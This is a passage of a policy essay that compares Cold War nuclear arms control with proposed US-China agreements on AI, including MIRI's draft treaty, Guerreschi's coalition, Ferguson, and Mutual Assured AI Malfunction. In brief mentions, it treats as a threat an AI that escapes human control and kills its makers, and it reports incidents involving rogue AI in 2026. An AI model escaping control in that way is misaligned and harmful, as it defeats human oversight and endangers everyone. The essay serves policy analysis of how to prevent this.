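The main concession that the crisis might still explain is Khrushchev's acceptance in July 1963 of the three-part ban without a moratorium on underground tests. Fear may have contributed, but not quickly, since he rejected a limited ban out of hand for more than six months after the crisis. Burr and Montford give more immediate credit to secret messages between the leaders and to Kennedy's speech at American University on June 10, which called for easing the Cold War. Khrushchev later told Averell Harriman, the American negotiator, that it was the greatest speech by an American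 president since Roosevelt, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *John F. Kennedy's Strategy of Peace Speech*.

### Crises that set the talks back

If shared danger leads rivals to agree, earlier crises should have helped too. Two of them did the opposite.

On May 1, 1960, the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 over its territory. The quarrel that followed ended any chance of completing the test ban in Paris. The Soviet Union resumed testing on September 1, 1961, during the Berlin crisis, and the United States followed within weeks. In October the Soviet Union exploded a 50-megaton bomb. The four nuclear powers conducted a record 178 tests in 1962, according to the Arms Control Association.

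The Berlin crisis of 1961 may have been more dangerous than the Cuban missile crisis. Wenger and Suri (2000), in *The Nuclear Revolution, Social Dissent, and the Evolution of Détente*, point out that both superpowers had vital interests in Berlin, whereas Cuba was far from the Soviet Union. Kennedy and Khrushchev had also threatened war over the city without either knowing whether the other was bluffing. Paul Nitze, who worked in the Pentagon during both crises, thought the risk of a nuclear confrontation was greater over Berlin.

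A defender of the step-by-step reading could answer that Cuba persuaded people they had nearly lost control, while Berlin only frightened them. This is plausible, given what happened on October 27. If so, danger alone isn't enough to produce agreements, and nobody can know in advance whether the next crisis will resemble Berlin or Cuba.

### Fallout, allies and satellites

The contents of the agreements also suggest what caused them. The hotline addressed a problem the leaders had just experienced during the crisis. The test ban addressed radioactive fallout, which had alarmed people around the world since an American test contaminated a Japanese fishing crew in 1954. A later US government study tentatively estimated that fallout from the 1950s tests may have caused more than 11,000 American deaths. The treaty banned its signatories from setting off explosions that spread fallout but allowed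 those that did not, which suggests that the risk of war was not the governments' main concern in agreeing to it.

But fallout also harmed people on both sides. It built up gradually, and governments could respond to it without first going to the brink of war. This somewhat supports the step-by-step reading and weakens the idea that rivals need a near-disaster to reach an agreement.

Even without the Cuban crisis, both governments would have had reasons to want a test ban. Both worried about other countries getting the bomb. Kennedy warned in March 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, and China concerned him most. His advisers hoped a test ban would pressure Beijing or at least isolate it. Moscow was by then quarreling openly with China, and Harriman believed Khrushchev wanted to use the treaty against the Chinese.

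The main Soviet worry about proliferation was West Germany. The United States had proposed a NATO nuclear fleet with European crews, and Moscow feared it would bring the Germans closer to a bomb. As McDonnell describes, Washington and Moscow settled this between 1964 and 1966 with a deal that denied West Germany an independent nuclear force and opened the way to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. President Johnson wanted to reduce the risk of nuclear war, but McDonnell finds that cooperation works best when neither side expects to gain much advantage over the other, leaders think long-term, and cheating is hard to hide. He recommends emphasizing common threats, though only as a negotiating tactic.

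The case that parity and mutual vulnerability led to agreement is much stronger for 1972 than for 1963, when the United States had far more warheads than the Soviet Union and the two sides still agreed to limit tests. By 1972 the Soviet Union had caught up in long-range missiles, and satellites could count launchers, so neither country had to admit inspectors. The missile-defense treaty deliberately kept each country open to attack, on the theory that a well-defended country might be tempted to strike first. These conditions had taken a decade to develop, and by then both countries had different leaders.

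Later deals also did not require a shared theory of what made the world safe. *Negotiating Primacy* (2025) argues that in the talks leading to the START I treaty on strategic weapons, each superpower used its own idea of "strategic stability" to advance its own agenda. Rivals can therefore sign the same text for different reasons, which bears on the concern of Boudreaux and colleagues that the major powers will struggle to agree on AI until they share some idea of stability.

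The evidence suggests that the crisis made a limited test ban easier to conclude and probably hastened it, though a ban might well have been concluded in 1963 anyway. The crisis contributed more to the hotline than to any other agreement. The later treaties had other important causes.

### Three inspections or seven

Even after the Cuban missile crisis, the superpowers could not agree on a comprehensive test ban. Seismographs sometimes could not distinguish a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites. In the early 1960s it usually asked for 20 visits a year, enough to check a fifth of the unidentified tremors it expected on Soviet territory.

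After the crisis, both sides moved closer on the number of inspections, but not far enough to agree. Khrushchev believed that an American negotiator had offered to accept two to four, but Kennedy wrote in his *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* (1963) that the negotiator said he had mentioned only eight to ten. In April 1963 the United States and Britain proposed seven, according to an official history held by the LBJ Presidential Library (2025). Kennedy was willing to consider six or even five if the procedures were right, but the Soviet Union would not go above three.

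*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) observes that the Soviet offer of three inspections a year and the American demand for seven were political judgments about how much uncertainty each government would tolerate, and that neither number came from a technical expert. The American demand was also partly the result of a mistake. After a series of underground tests in 1958, Air Force analysts greatly overestimated the number of small Soviet earthquakes, which made cheating look easier to hide. Soviet negotiators rightly disputed the figures, but the analysts' work was so secret that nobody found the error for several years.

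Khrushchev had a reason to resist inspections that was unrelated to cheating. He wrote in his memoirs that foreign inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". This is the conflict between inspection and secrecy that Coe and Vaynman describe. His admission is good evidence that rivals need parity, since a stronger Soviet Union would have had less to hide. The episode gives little support to the claim that fear is enough to produce an agreement, because the two leaders had just been through a frightening two weeks and still failed to close a gap of four inspections a year.

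### Learning only from the crises that ended well

The treaties of 1963–1972 cannot show that it is safe to wait for a shared scare before making agreements. If the Cuban missile crisis had ended in nuclear war, few people would be writing about the agreements that follow shared danger. Those who study the crisis today would therefore see treaties after a near-disaster whether such crises usually end peacefully or usually end in war.

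If each crisis has a chance p of ending in nuclear war, the chance of getting through n crises without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. At one in three, the low end of Kennedy's reported estimate for Cuba, the chance of surviving two such crises is 44 percent. If he was far too pessimistic and the true risk was one in twenty, two crises would still carry about a 10 percent chance of nuclear war. As Berlin shows, a crisis that ends peacefully may not produce a treaty.

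This is an objection to the advice, not to the historical claim. Someone could believe that the Cuban missile crisis caused the test ban and still think it reckless to wait for a similar crisis.

Defenders of the step-by-step reading reply that governments had not passed up a workable early treaty before the 1962 crisis. Bohr's appeals, the Baruch Plan and Gromyko's draft all failed. So did Eisenhower's Open Skies proposal of July 1955, under which each superpower would have let the other's aircraft photograph its territory. Moscow rejected it within two weeks. These defenders argue that the danger of war existed whether or not diplomats drafted ambitious schemes, and that it would be strange to ignore the only approach that produced treaties just because the period was so dangerous.

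That reply is persuasive about the large schemes, but it does not show that governments had to wait for a crisis before making smaller deals. Neither the Antarctic Treaty nor the testing moratorium needed a near-disaster first. The moratorium collapsed, but it stopped American, British and Soviet tests for almost three years. The record therefore supports seeking smaller agreements more strongly than it supports waiting for a crisis.

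The superpowers went through their most dangerous confrontations before they reached the mutual vulnerability that later made the 1972 agreements possible. Wenger and Suri trace both the Berlin and Cuban crises partly to Soviet fears that the United States was gaining the ability to destroy Soviet forces in a first strike. With AI, the superpowers may never reach a similar balance. Daley warns that if the AI race could give one side a lasting monopoly, there may be no comparable basis for restraint.

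### How the failure of 1946 affected later talks

Much of the argument over timing depends on whether a failed early attempt at an AI treaty hardens positions. If it does, a premature proposal could prevent governments from reaching a smaller agreement later. They lose little by proposing a treaty too soon if a failed attempt does no harm.

There is some evidence that the 1946 plan harmed later negotiations. It had already made smaller proposals for a hydrogen-bomb ban hard to offer in 1949 and 1952, and the habit of negotiating over everything at once continued. According to the Association for Diplomatic Studies and Training's *Negotiating the Limited Test Ban Treaty* (2016), Moscow first proposed a test ban as part of a wider disarmament agreement. Washington made a test ban conditional on progress in general disarmament until early 1959. A little over a year after it dropped that condition,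 the negotiators had most of a treaty. But general disarmament was a much older cause than the Baruch Plan, so the failure of 1946 is only partly to blame.

In 1958 Soviet negotiators also wanted a veto over inspections, as they had in 1946. But in May 1959 Khrushchev suggested fixing the number of visits in advance, so that nobody would have to vote on each one. This shift left the two sides disagreeing about the number of visits rather than the principle of a veto, a much narrower dispute but one they still could not settle.

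Soviet fear of inspectors came from military weakness and secrecy, so it would probably have existed without the Baruch Plan. American officials gave it some justification, since Eisenhower valued inspections partly as a way to get "qualified observers" into the Soviet Union. Moscow became much more open only under Mikhail Gorbachev, and the change of leader mattered more than the time that had passed since 1946. According to the Encyclopedia.com entry *Arms Control*, Gorbachev halted underground tests from 1985 to 1987 and let American scientists set up seismic equipment near Soviet test sites.

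The case that the failure helped rests mainly on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which grew out of Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace program. It was founded in 1957 to promote civilian nuclear power and check that countries did not divert it to weapons. In the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Joseph Nye, 1987* (1987), Nye explains that the US government hoped exporting peaceful technology would give it leverage over how other countries used it. The agency's inspectors concentrate on uranium and plutonium, as the Acheson–Lilienthal Report had recommended. This does not prove that the report influenced the agency, because anyone trying to control nuclear weapons would have to start with the material they are made of.

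Unlike the 1946 plan, the agency's system let governments keep their own nuclear plants if they promised not to misuse them and let inspectors check. Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues had rejected this arrangement as unworkable, and some of the problems they predicted occurred. A country can obey the rules while building nearly everything it needs for a bomb. In the 1990s the agency discovered that Romania and North Korea had secretly extracted plutonium and that Iraq had run a covert weapons program.

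Yet governments strengthened the weak system after each alarm. When India tested a nuclear device in 1974, exporting countries agreed on a list of equipment they would sell only under international safeguards. After the discoveries in Iraq, the agency drew up stricter inspection rules, which now apply in the 140 countries that have accepted them. Neither alarm brought the superpowers to the edge of war, but governments could respond quickly because a treaty and a body of inspectors already existed.

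## AI treaty proposals that cite the nuclear failure as a reason to act now

Governments have no treaty on superintelligence and no body of inspectors that they could strengthen after an alarm. Several writers want the United States and China to start work on both now, before superintelligence exists and before anything like the Cuban missile crisis.

The most detailed plan is the draft agreement that Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in November 2025. MIRI is a nonprofit that has warned about superintelligence for more than two decades.

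### A ban on large-scale training and some research

Scher and colleagues would limit training, the process that gives an AI model its abilities. They measure the scale of training in floating-point operations, the individual calculations that chips perform.

| Scale of training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Treaty officials must approve and monitor it, and developers may use only methods on an approved list |
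| Above 10²⁴ | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ | Banned |

These limits are well below the amount of computation leading companies were already using to train models. China's DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft cites an estimate that about 30 models had passed 10²⁵ by 2025. The draft would let people keep using such models but ban training new ones on that scale.

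Inspectors would look for violations mainly by tracking AI chips. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. Large data centers are hard to hide because they use so much power. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, points out that one H100 uses about as much as an average home, so 50,000 use as much as a town. He thinks about three factories make the main component of nearly all AI chips, which would make new chips fairly easy to track. He is less sure that governments could find the small clusters that already exist.

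This approach resembles the Acheson–Lilienthal Report's plan to control uranium. Both focus on a scarce physical input and spare inspectors from judging intentions. Under the MIRI draft, unauthorized training above the limits "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence".

The draft also bans research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this work, and propose detecting it through interviews, whistleblowers and spies. Scher called this one of the plan's weak points. The consultants of 1946 had rejected a system of national promises partly because inspectors would have had to keep track of scientists.

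The United States and China would run the agreement through a two-member council in which each had a veto. Other countries would join later.

### Why delay could make an agreement harder to check

Scher and colleagues argue that the same treaty would work less well if governments signed it later. Developers keep finding more efficient training methods, and the computation needed to reach a given level of ability has historically fallen by about a factor of three each year. To keep the same assurance, inspectors would have to lower the 16-chip limit to about five chips after one year, fewer than two after two years, and less than one after three. They would eventually have to monitor ordinary computers, which Scher and colleagues consider impractical and wrong.

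The decline may be faster, perhaps as much as 60-fold a year, according to a December 2025 post by MIRI. At that rate, the limit would fall to a single chip in about eight months. The draft includes the ban on research to slow this decline, despite the difficulty of enforcing it.

Delay also raises the chance that someone will train a dangerous model before the treaty takes effect. Inspectors would then have to control how people run the model as well as how companies train new ones, which would be more intrusive. Meanwhile, chips would spread to more places, and governments might build secret data centers. Scher and colleagues think large ones probably did not exist in 2025.

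In 1946 the difficulty was deciding who would give up what first, and checking nuclear agreements became easier in later decades as satellites and seismographs improved. Scher and colleagues argue for acting early on AI because they expect checking to get harder. But some of the tools for checking are still at an early stage. Scher and colleagues say that current chips are not secure enough to report reliably on their own use if a hostile government owns them. Two other methods need more research: limiting the flow of data between groups of chips so that the groups cannot train a large model together, and rerunning samples of past work to confirm what the chips did.

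Verification tools would therefore improve during a delay, but verification itself would become harder. Nobody has measured how fast the tools are improving, so the threefold annual decline does not by itself prove that a treaty signed in three years would be unverifiable. It is still a strong reason to develop the tools and locate the chips immediately. This argument does not depend on how Stalin would have responded to an early offer, so it is stronger than arguments that rely on the 1940s.

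MIRI's draft takes little from the 1940s. Scher and colleagues model its clauses on agreements that governments signed, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Chemical Weapons Convention and the START treaties on strategic weapons. They cite the protocol on blinding lasers as a precedent for banning something that doesn't exist yet, but note that it is weaker than what they need. Most of these agreements came after the Cuban missile crisis, in the period that the step-by-step reading relies on.

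### Political will without a Hiroshima

Scher and colleagues admit that neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough in mid-2025 to accept a halt. They believe leaders would act if they understood the risk, which they say many experts put at around a 10 percent chance of human extinction. Applied to the bomb, this belief would mean that leaders with more foresight would have accepted international control. Zaidi and Dafoe consider that possible, but only in a very different world.

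One objection is that AI has done nothing comparable to Hiroshima. Governments failed to agree on nuclear control in 1946 even after seeing two cities destroyed, and AI treaty advocates are asking for a larger sacrifice based on a forecast. Scher accepts that people do not yet see AI as dangerous in the way they see nuclear weapons, and that far more money is at stake in AI than in the ozone-depleting chemicals that governments banned.

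He answers that superintelligence would threaten whoever built it. A bomb gives its owner an advantage, but an AI that escaped human control could kill its makers along with everyone else, so a government that understood this would have no reason to race. This is an important difference from 1946, when each side could reasonably want the weapon for itself. But the danger would restrain only leaders who expected to lose control. A leader who thought his engineers could control the system would want it, much as Stalin wanted the bomb.

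MIRI's *Summary* offers a second reply, that a lack of political support is true of many policies "right up until it suddenly isn't." It says a crisis or near miss, a surge of public support, or better understanding among policymakers could change the situation. On the step-by-step reading, governments need the first of these, a crisis or near miss.

Support for slowing AI development grew in 2026. MIRI reports that heads of AI companies and more than a thousand employees called for a possible slowdown after a series of incidents involving rogue AI. Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who writes an AI newsletter, describes a statement in which about 1,337 employees asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Bohr had no comparable support in 1944. However, the employees asked for the means to slow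 down, which is easier to grant than a halt.

Scher and colleagues also describe a gradual route. The United States and China would begin by issuing a joint declaration and sharing some information, then set up secure communication channels and notify each other of major training runs, and only later negotiate limits. This is close to what the step-by-step reading recommends, though Scher and colleagues call it a hypothetical path, not a recommendation. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a version on the website of the MIRI book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, advises against smaller steps that would let AI development continue for now, warning that the danger may not become much clearer before it is too late. That is a reason to prefer the large treaty, but it doesn't help a government that can't get the other side to sign one.

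### Blaming the veto

The Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI draws much more directly on 1946. Its founder, the activist Rufo Guerreschi, admires the Baruch Plan's ambition and wants a global organization with similar authority over AI. The coalition proposes an agency to set and enforce safety standards, a public laboratory to develop safe AI, and an agency for secure computing. Hatz finds the same inspiration in academic work by Emery-Xu and colleagues (2024), which revives the Acheson–Lilienthal idea of international control.

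In *As States Charge Towards Superintelligence, we Urgently Need a "Baruch Plan for AI"*, Guerreschi attributes the failure of 1946 to the rule requiring all five permanent members of the Security Council to consent. He would instead use a constituent assembly modeled on the one that wrote the US Constitution. As few as seven countries could begin the process, and richer, more populous and more powerful countries would get more votes. The United States and China could join only together. To attract members, he would offer early joiners a share in a public laboratory. He expects the laboratory and the treaty organization together to cost at least $15 billion. He also hopes to recruit places such as Taiwan and the Netherlands, whose companies the superpowers rely on for chips.

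Guerreschi's plan assumes that a better procedure would have produced nuclear control in 1946. The historical record is against this. Moscow objected to the Baruch Plan partly because a pro-American majority could have outvoted it, so removing the veto earlier in the process would have made the offer worse. An assembly also could not have sent geologists into Soviet territory without Stalin's permission. The US Constitution, which Guerreschi uses as his model, had the same limitation, since it took effect only among the states that ratified it. He accepts that the great powers would eventually have to join, but argues that the process should work towards their approval instead of starting with it. That might work for a standards agency, but a halt that leaves out the leading developers would not stop superintelligence from being developed.

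Guerreschi (2024) also answers the objection about Hiroshima in *Keynote of Rufo Guerreschi at the Harnessing AI Risk Pre-Summit*, arguing that the plans of 1946 came less from the bombing than from scientists who foresaw larger arsenals and more powerful weapons. He is partly right, since Bohr, Bush and Conant all wanted some form of international control before the first test. But no government offered it until after Hiroshima, and even then the proposals did not produce a treaty.

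The Coalition has since changed its approach. Guerreschi (2025) wrote in *Introducing the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI* that the world could not rely on the United States and China to define the treaty, but said in a later appeal for funds that "it is all in the hands of two men", Donald Trump and Xi Jinping. The Coalition now concentrates on people who might persuade Trump. It held a roundtable in Washington in September 2026 and says it has working channels to four of the twelve people it considers most influential.

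The Coalition argues that Trump's low approval ratings give him a reason to seek a historic achievement. A commenter discussing the LessWrong post *Persuading Trump of a proper US-China-led AI treaty* compared this to expecting a gambler to start making good bets because he is deep in debt. The Coalition's new strategy also gives up much of its original diagnosis, because if two leaders can decide the matter, the voting rules were not the main obstacle.

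### Early talks without a grand treaty

In *The Path to AI Arms Control* (2023), the former US secretary of state Henry Kissinger and the political scientist Graham Allison argued for starting with the American and Chinese governments. They urged President Biden to meet Xi privately that November. The two leaders would tell each other how they judged the risks and what they were doing about them, and a group of American and Chinese scientists would prepare further talks. Kissinger and Allison also wanted companies to test new models for extreme risks before releasing them. In the longer run, they wanted an international agency like the one for atomic energy.

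In "The Path to AI Arms Control" (2023), Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison argue that proposals to pause AI, abolish it or put it under a world body repeat nuclear-era schemes that failed, because each would require leading states to subordinate their sovereignty. They admire more limited agreements, such as the test ban and the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Nuclear arms control developed over decades, but they argue that governments have to restrain AI before they build it into their defenses. They cite experts who expected machines to begin setting their own objectives within about five years.

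These proposals depend on the assumption that rivals could have reached limited nuclear agreements sooner if they had talked sooner. Some evidence supports this. Washington never asked Moscow about a ban on hydrogen bombs in 1949, when such a ban might have been verifiable from a distance. But the superpowers discussed missiles with multiple warheads before deploying them, and the talks failed.

Kissinger and Allison also pass over the best 1940s parallel to their own proposal, Stimson's advice to approach Moscow directly. They describe Acheson's committee as a way of carrying out Stimson's idea, and then describe the Soviet rejection of the Baruch Plan that followed. But Truman's government had gone to the UN instead, so the plan's failure doesn't show what private talks between the two governments would have achieved.

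The United States and China have tried early talks on AI at least once. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that their first official dialogue on AI, in Geneva in 2024, made no meaningful progress. The United States sent technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while China sent diplomats who wanted US chip export controls lifted. The two countries did agree that year to restrict AI control over nuclear weapons, a narrow step that Scher and colleagues want to build on. Early talks can therefore produce narrow agreements, but Kissinger and Allison offer no method of verifying a broader one. They note that constraints on nuclear weapons emerged where each side could see and count what the other had, and that AI is much harder to observe.

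### Ferguson's détente

The historian Niall Ferguson also wants to move straight to the kind of deals that followed the Cuban missile crisis. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, Ferguson (2026) compares the present with the American atomic monopoly of 1945–1949. When he wrote in June, the United States had Anthropic's Mythos, a model that can find and exploit serious flaws in widely used software, and China had nothing equal to it. Anthropic expected others to catch up within six to eighteen months.

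Ferguson fears that China will act before then. He thinks it might take control of trade around Taiwan, perhaps by claiming the right to collect customs duties, to gain access to the factories that make nearly all the most advanced chips. He sees this as the new Cold War's equivalent of the Cuban missile crisis, and wants the US and China to reach détente, an easing of hostility, without such a crisis first. They would agree on AI arms control and prevent models as powerful as Mythos from spreading to others. American companies would also stop releasing ever more powerful models to the public.

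He draws on both readings of nuclear history. Like the act-early reading, he treats a temporary monopoly as a reason to hurry and refuses to wait for a shared scare. But his model is the step-by-step record of non-proliferation and arms limits, and he does not argue for a world authority. He also accepts the argument about parity, and writes that the Soviet Union would not discuss limits until it had caught up in strategic forces. He says China should behave differently "precisely because it is behind" and therefore vulnerable to an American attack.

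Ferguson's argument depends on a weaker rival choosing to bargain because it is weak. The Soviet Union did the reverse: Stalin responded to the American monopoly by building his own bomb, and Khrushchev later refused more inspections because they would have revealed Soviet weakness. Ferguson expects China to act differently because American leaders now show less restraint than Truman did, which gives Beijing more to fear from waiting. But a threatening government is also harder to trust, as Stimson warned in 1945.

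### Who gains if everyone stops now

When the leading country proposes a limit, its rival may suspect that the aim is to preserve the lead. Hatz reports that one of the works she reviewed attributes the Soviet rejection of the Baruch Plan to the suspicion that it would cement the American position, and RAND researchers have criticized unequal offers on AI. Ferguson's proposal is open to the same suspicion. He says that the United States and China should use their "duopoly on advanced AI" to stop the spread of Mythos-level models, although by his own account only one of them had such a model. He does not say whether China could build its own first. If it could not, the deal would preserve the American lead, and if it could, the deal would have to wait for rough parity. Chinese officials would also have evidence for their suspicion, because Ferguson quotes a May 2026 statement by Anthropic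 that American policy should aim "to lock in a 12-24 month lead".

Ferguson answers that the United States must restrain itself too, and that it cannot afford an arms race when it spends more on interest than on defense. Scher and colleagues give a more concrete answer. They list giving up the American lead as a drawback of their plan, which would apply the same training limits to the United States and China and give China an equal veto. That is fairer than the 1946 plan, which would have let the United States keep its bombs until the end. But whoever had better models when the treaty took effect could keep using them.

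The country that is behind would also want to know when the limits would end. Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for ending them, such as an established consensus that methods for controlling superintelligence work, but leave the details open. Finke reports that some people see disagreement over ending the limits as a barrier to any deal. None of the arms-control and environmental treaties he surveyed sets out conditions for ending the whole agreement. He recommends a fixed period, after which a new organization would specify when development could safely resume. Countries could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, about as long as the fastest construction of a leading data center had taken.

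The MIRI draft makes leaving much harder. A country would have to give twelve months' notice and hand over or disable its larger clusters of AI chips before it left. This is meant to stop a country from leaving with its chips and starting to race at once. But Finke warns that an agreement that takes away too much sovereignty is more likely to be broken, and it may also attract fewer signatures.

### Enforcement by force

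If sanctions and diplomacy fail, the MIRI draft lets members use cyberattacks, chip seizures and military strikes to stop the development of superintelligence, including against countries that never signed. Any attacker would have to explain its action publicly, limit it to AI facilities and stop once the threat was gone. The council would review the action afterward.

These rules could allow a treaty to authorize coercion. The council acts only by consensus, and at first its only members would be the United States and China, so each could block a finding against itself but no other country could. The version on the book's website has a fifteen-member council that decides most questions by majority vote. That would give smaller countries more protection, but the great powers could be outvoted, as Moscow feared it would be in 1946.

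Scher and colleagues reply that states already use force against weapons programs, and that written rules would make abuse less likely. Their examples include the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's uranium plants, the Israeli and American airstrikes on Iran in 2025, and the bombing of Iraq in 1998 after it obstructed inspectors. The Iraqi case also counts against their argument, because Iraq obstructed the inspectors out of fear of how the United States would use their findings. A country has more reason to keep inspectors out if their findings could be used to justify bombing it.

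In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose relying on threats of sabotage without a treaty. They argue that a state seeking AI dominance should expect its rivals to hack its project or, if that fails, attack its data centers. If every state expects this, none should try. They call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction.

Americans who proposed preventive war in the 1940s wanted the leading country to threaten the one behind. Hendrycks and his co-authors would let the weaker side threaten the leader too. This would create a kind of mutual vulnerability before anyone had superintelligence, so rivals would not have to wait for a balance of forces like the one that preceded the nuclear agreements of 1972. Attacking data centers is also more practical than striking Soviet atomic plants would have been, because large data centers are easy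 to find.

Deterrence of this kind works only if each side can tell how far along the other is and both know what would provoke an attack. Neither is easy when progress comes partly from better algorithms. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) tries to identify the changes the scheme would need to meet the conditions for deterrence. Ferguson describes how the scheme could fail, since a government that expected an attack on its own systems might strike first.

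## AI policy advice that cites the nuclear failure as a reason to go step by step

Many writers who draw on the same nuclear history advise governments to start small, and some advise them not to negotiate limits at all. They disagree about which features of that history matter for AI, so evidence against one writer's argument may not weaken the others.

According to Hatz, Boudreaux and colleagues at the think tank RAND hold that the great powers need a common interest before they can agree on much. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, writing in AI Frontiers, reject the nuclear model altogether. In a 2025 collection from Perry World House, a research center at the University of Pennsylvania, Sarah Kreps says she wants rivals to show each other more of what they are building. Perry World House (2026) has since started a project to find modest agreements on AI and nuclear weapons. Dodge and Hochberg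 (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, expect China to cheat on any treaty.

The table summarizes the papers' advice. Some entries in the last two columns are inferences from a paper's reasoning, because not every paper states both a condition for going further and a claim about what might have happened.

| Author | First step | What could justify a larger step | What must be true of the past |
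|---|---|---|---|
| Boudreaux and colleagues | Develop a shared idea of "AI stability" | Both powers come to see restraint as a benefit | Without mutual vulnerability, there would have been no Non-Proliferation Treaty |
| Horowitz and Kahn | Set AI standards for each field through existing bodies | A breakthrough that gives its owner a lasting lead | Nuclear controls would have failed without scarce materials to withhold |
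| Kreps | Disclose capabilities in small, verifiable steps | Earlier disclosures reduce misjudgment | Clearer information would have prevented some crises between 1945 and 1962 |
| Perry World House | Find AI–nuclear measures that Beijing would accept | Rivals settle some of their political disputes | Cold War treaties worked because there were only two superpowers |
| Dodge and Hochberg | Deny China chips and know-how, without a treaty | A change in China's political aims | Democracies would have been safer without arms treaties |

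### A common interest in stopping the spread

Boudreaux and colleagues think broad agreement has to wait for both mutual vulnerability and a shared wish to stop the technology spreading. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is better evidence for the shared wish than for mutual vulnerability. The United States and the Soviet Union both feared other countries getting the bomb, and they had settled the question of West Germany's access to nuclear weapons by 1966, when the United States still had far more warheads.

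AI may already raise a similar fear. In the same collection as Kreps, the political scientist James Fearon argues that advanced AI will not let one nuclear power safely disarm another, because nobody could test such an attack realistically and the defender could use decoys or other means of delivery. He worries more that AI will help individuals and small groups make biological or chemical weapons. Both Washington and Beijing would have reason to fear such groups. If Fearon is right, the two governments remain vulnerable to each other's nuclear weapons and share an interest in limiting who can use the most dangerous AI, though they would still have to recognize that interest.

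Hatz describes NPT+, a plan by Emery-Xu and colleagues to limit the spread of advanced AI, set norms for its use and share its benefits. But the original Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty let the superpowers keep building warheads. A close copy would let the United States and China, the countries most likely to build superintelligence, keep developing more capable AI. Such a treaty could reduce misuse by others while doing little about the danger that most worries advocates of acting early.

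### Rules for each field

Horowitz and Kahn give three reasons why AI does not fit the nuclear model. AI has many more uses, most of them civilian. Its inputs are harder to withhold than enriched uranium or plutonium, because smugglers have moved advanced chips into China, Chinese companies may learn to make their own, and anyone can copy software. Finally, even one crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, while the value of AI rises gradually with its performance. Horowitz and Kahn would rely on national regulators and on bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization, which already sets standards for air travel.

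Their second reason depends most on history. They describe the nuclear system as an export cartel, which works only when its members control something that others cannot get elsewhere. Uranium turned out to be plentiful, but governments could still watch the plants that turn it into bomb material, so those plants were more of a bottleneck than the ore. Chip factories are a similar bottleneck, at least for now.

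The line between safe and dangerous uses of nuclear technology was also less clear than people often assume. RWTH Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* observes that most proliferation crises were disputes over where that line lay. Governments adopted the controls they were willing to accept, even when more foolproof ones existed. This history supports starting with modest rules, but it weakens the claim that safe and dangerous uses of AI are too hard to separate for nuclear-style controls.

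Rules for each field also fail to cover general-purpose models that nobody has yet put to a particular use. An aviation regulator can test the software in an aircraft, but it has no responsibility for such a model. In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its Mythos Preview model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws across every major operating system and browser, a problem that no single industry's regulator could have dealt with.

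Horowitz and Kahn accept that superintelligence might give its maker a lasting advantage, but they call the concept ambiguous and unproven. If superintelligence did give such an advantage, the value of AI would no longer rise gradually, and much of their case against the nuclear model would fail.

### Making rivals easier to read

Kreps blames uncertainty for the crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba between 1945 and 1962. She proposes gradual disclosure. Governments and companies could publish test results and the scale of their training, open their hardware to audits, and let others check their energy use. She thinks this would work best if AI developed quickly and rivals could follow its progress.

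The early Cold War only partly supports Kreps's argument. Better information would have calmed some American fears, but it would also have exposed Soviet weakness and shown American planners where to aim. Khrushchev kept inspectors out to hide that weakness. Kreps sees a similar problem in AI, where a country that opens up may lose ground to one that stays secret, and China might see an advantage in secrecy.

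Gradual disclosure also takes time. Kreps assumed in 2025 that AI with general human ability was 15 to 30 years away. Miles Brundage, in the chapter after hers, predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable task done on a computer better and more cheaply than people. He thinks speed itself is the danger, because competitors skimp on safety, and he wants governments to adopt and verify strict standards worldwide soon. If his forecast is more accurate than hers, there may be time for only a few small steps.

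Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also in the 2025 collection, argue that even a small inspection could be difficult because military and civilian AI often share the same systems, so inspectors would see a country's military and economic secrets together. Nuclear weapons, by contrast, came from a narrow industry with visible plants. They propose an "AI cartel" of leading governments and companies that would make military AI recognizable through measures such as distinct hardware or verifiable watermarks. Companies would join to win government business and avoid exclusion from valuable markets.

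This proposal applies Vaynman's earlier work with Coe on how much an inspection reveals. It gives a small agreement a clear purpose, since inspectors who could tell military systems from civilian ones would have less reason to look at the civilian ones. But it would not help much with superintelligence, which could be dangerous whether an army or a company built it.

### Where AI meets nuclear weapons

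Perry World House begins with the decline of nuclear diplomacy. New START, the treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026 without a successor. In May, the review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without an agreed document. Perry World House doubts that anyone can adapt the Cold War model for three nuclear peers, and it thinks their political disputes are probably too deep to resolve now. It is more hopeful about concern over military AI, which has already led to some modest cooperation.

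Critics of early agreements say that AI changes too quickly for diplomats. Perry World House answers that the relevant pace is that of military adoption, which takes years. An agreement on how AI may be used around nuclear weapons could therefore stay relevant for a while. This reasoning holds for military command but not for the training of new models, where better methods would quickly make fixed limits out of date.

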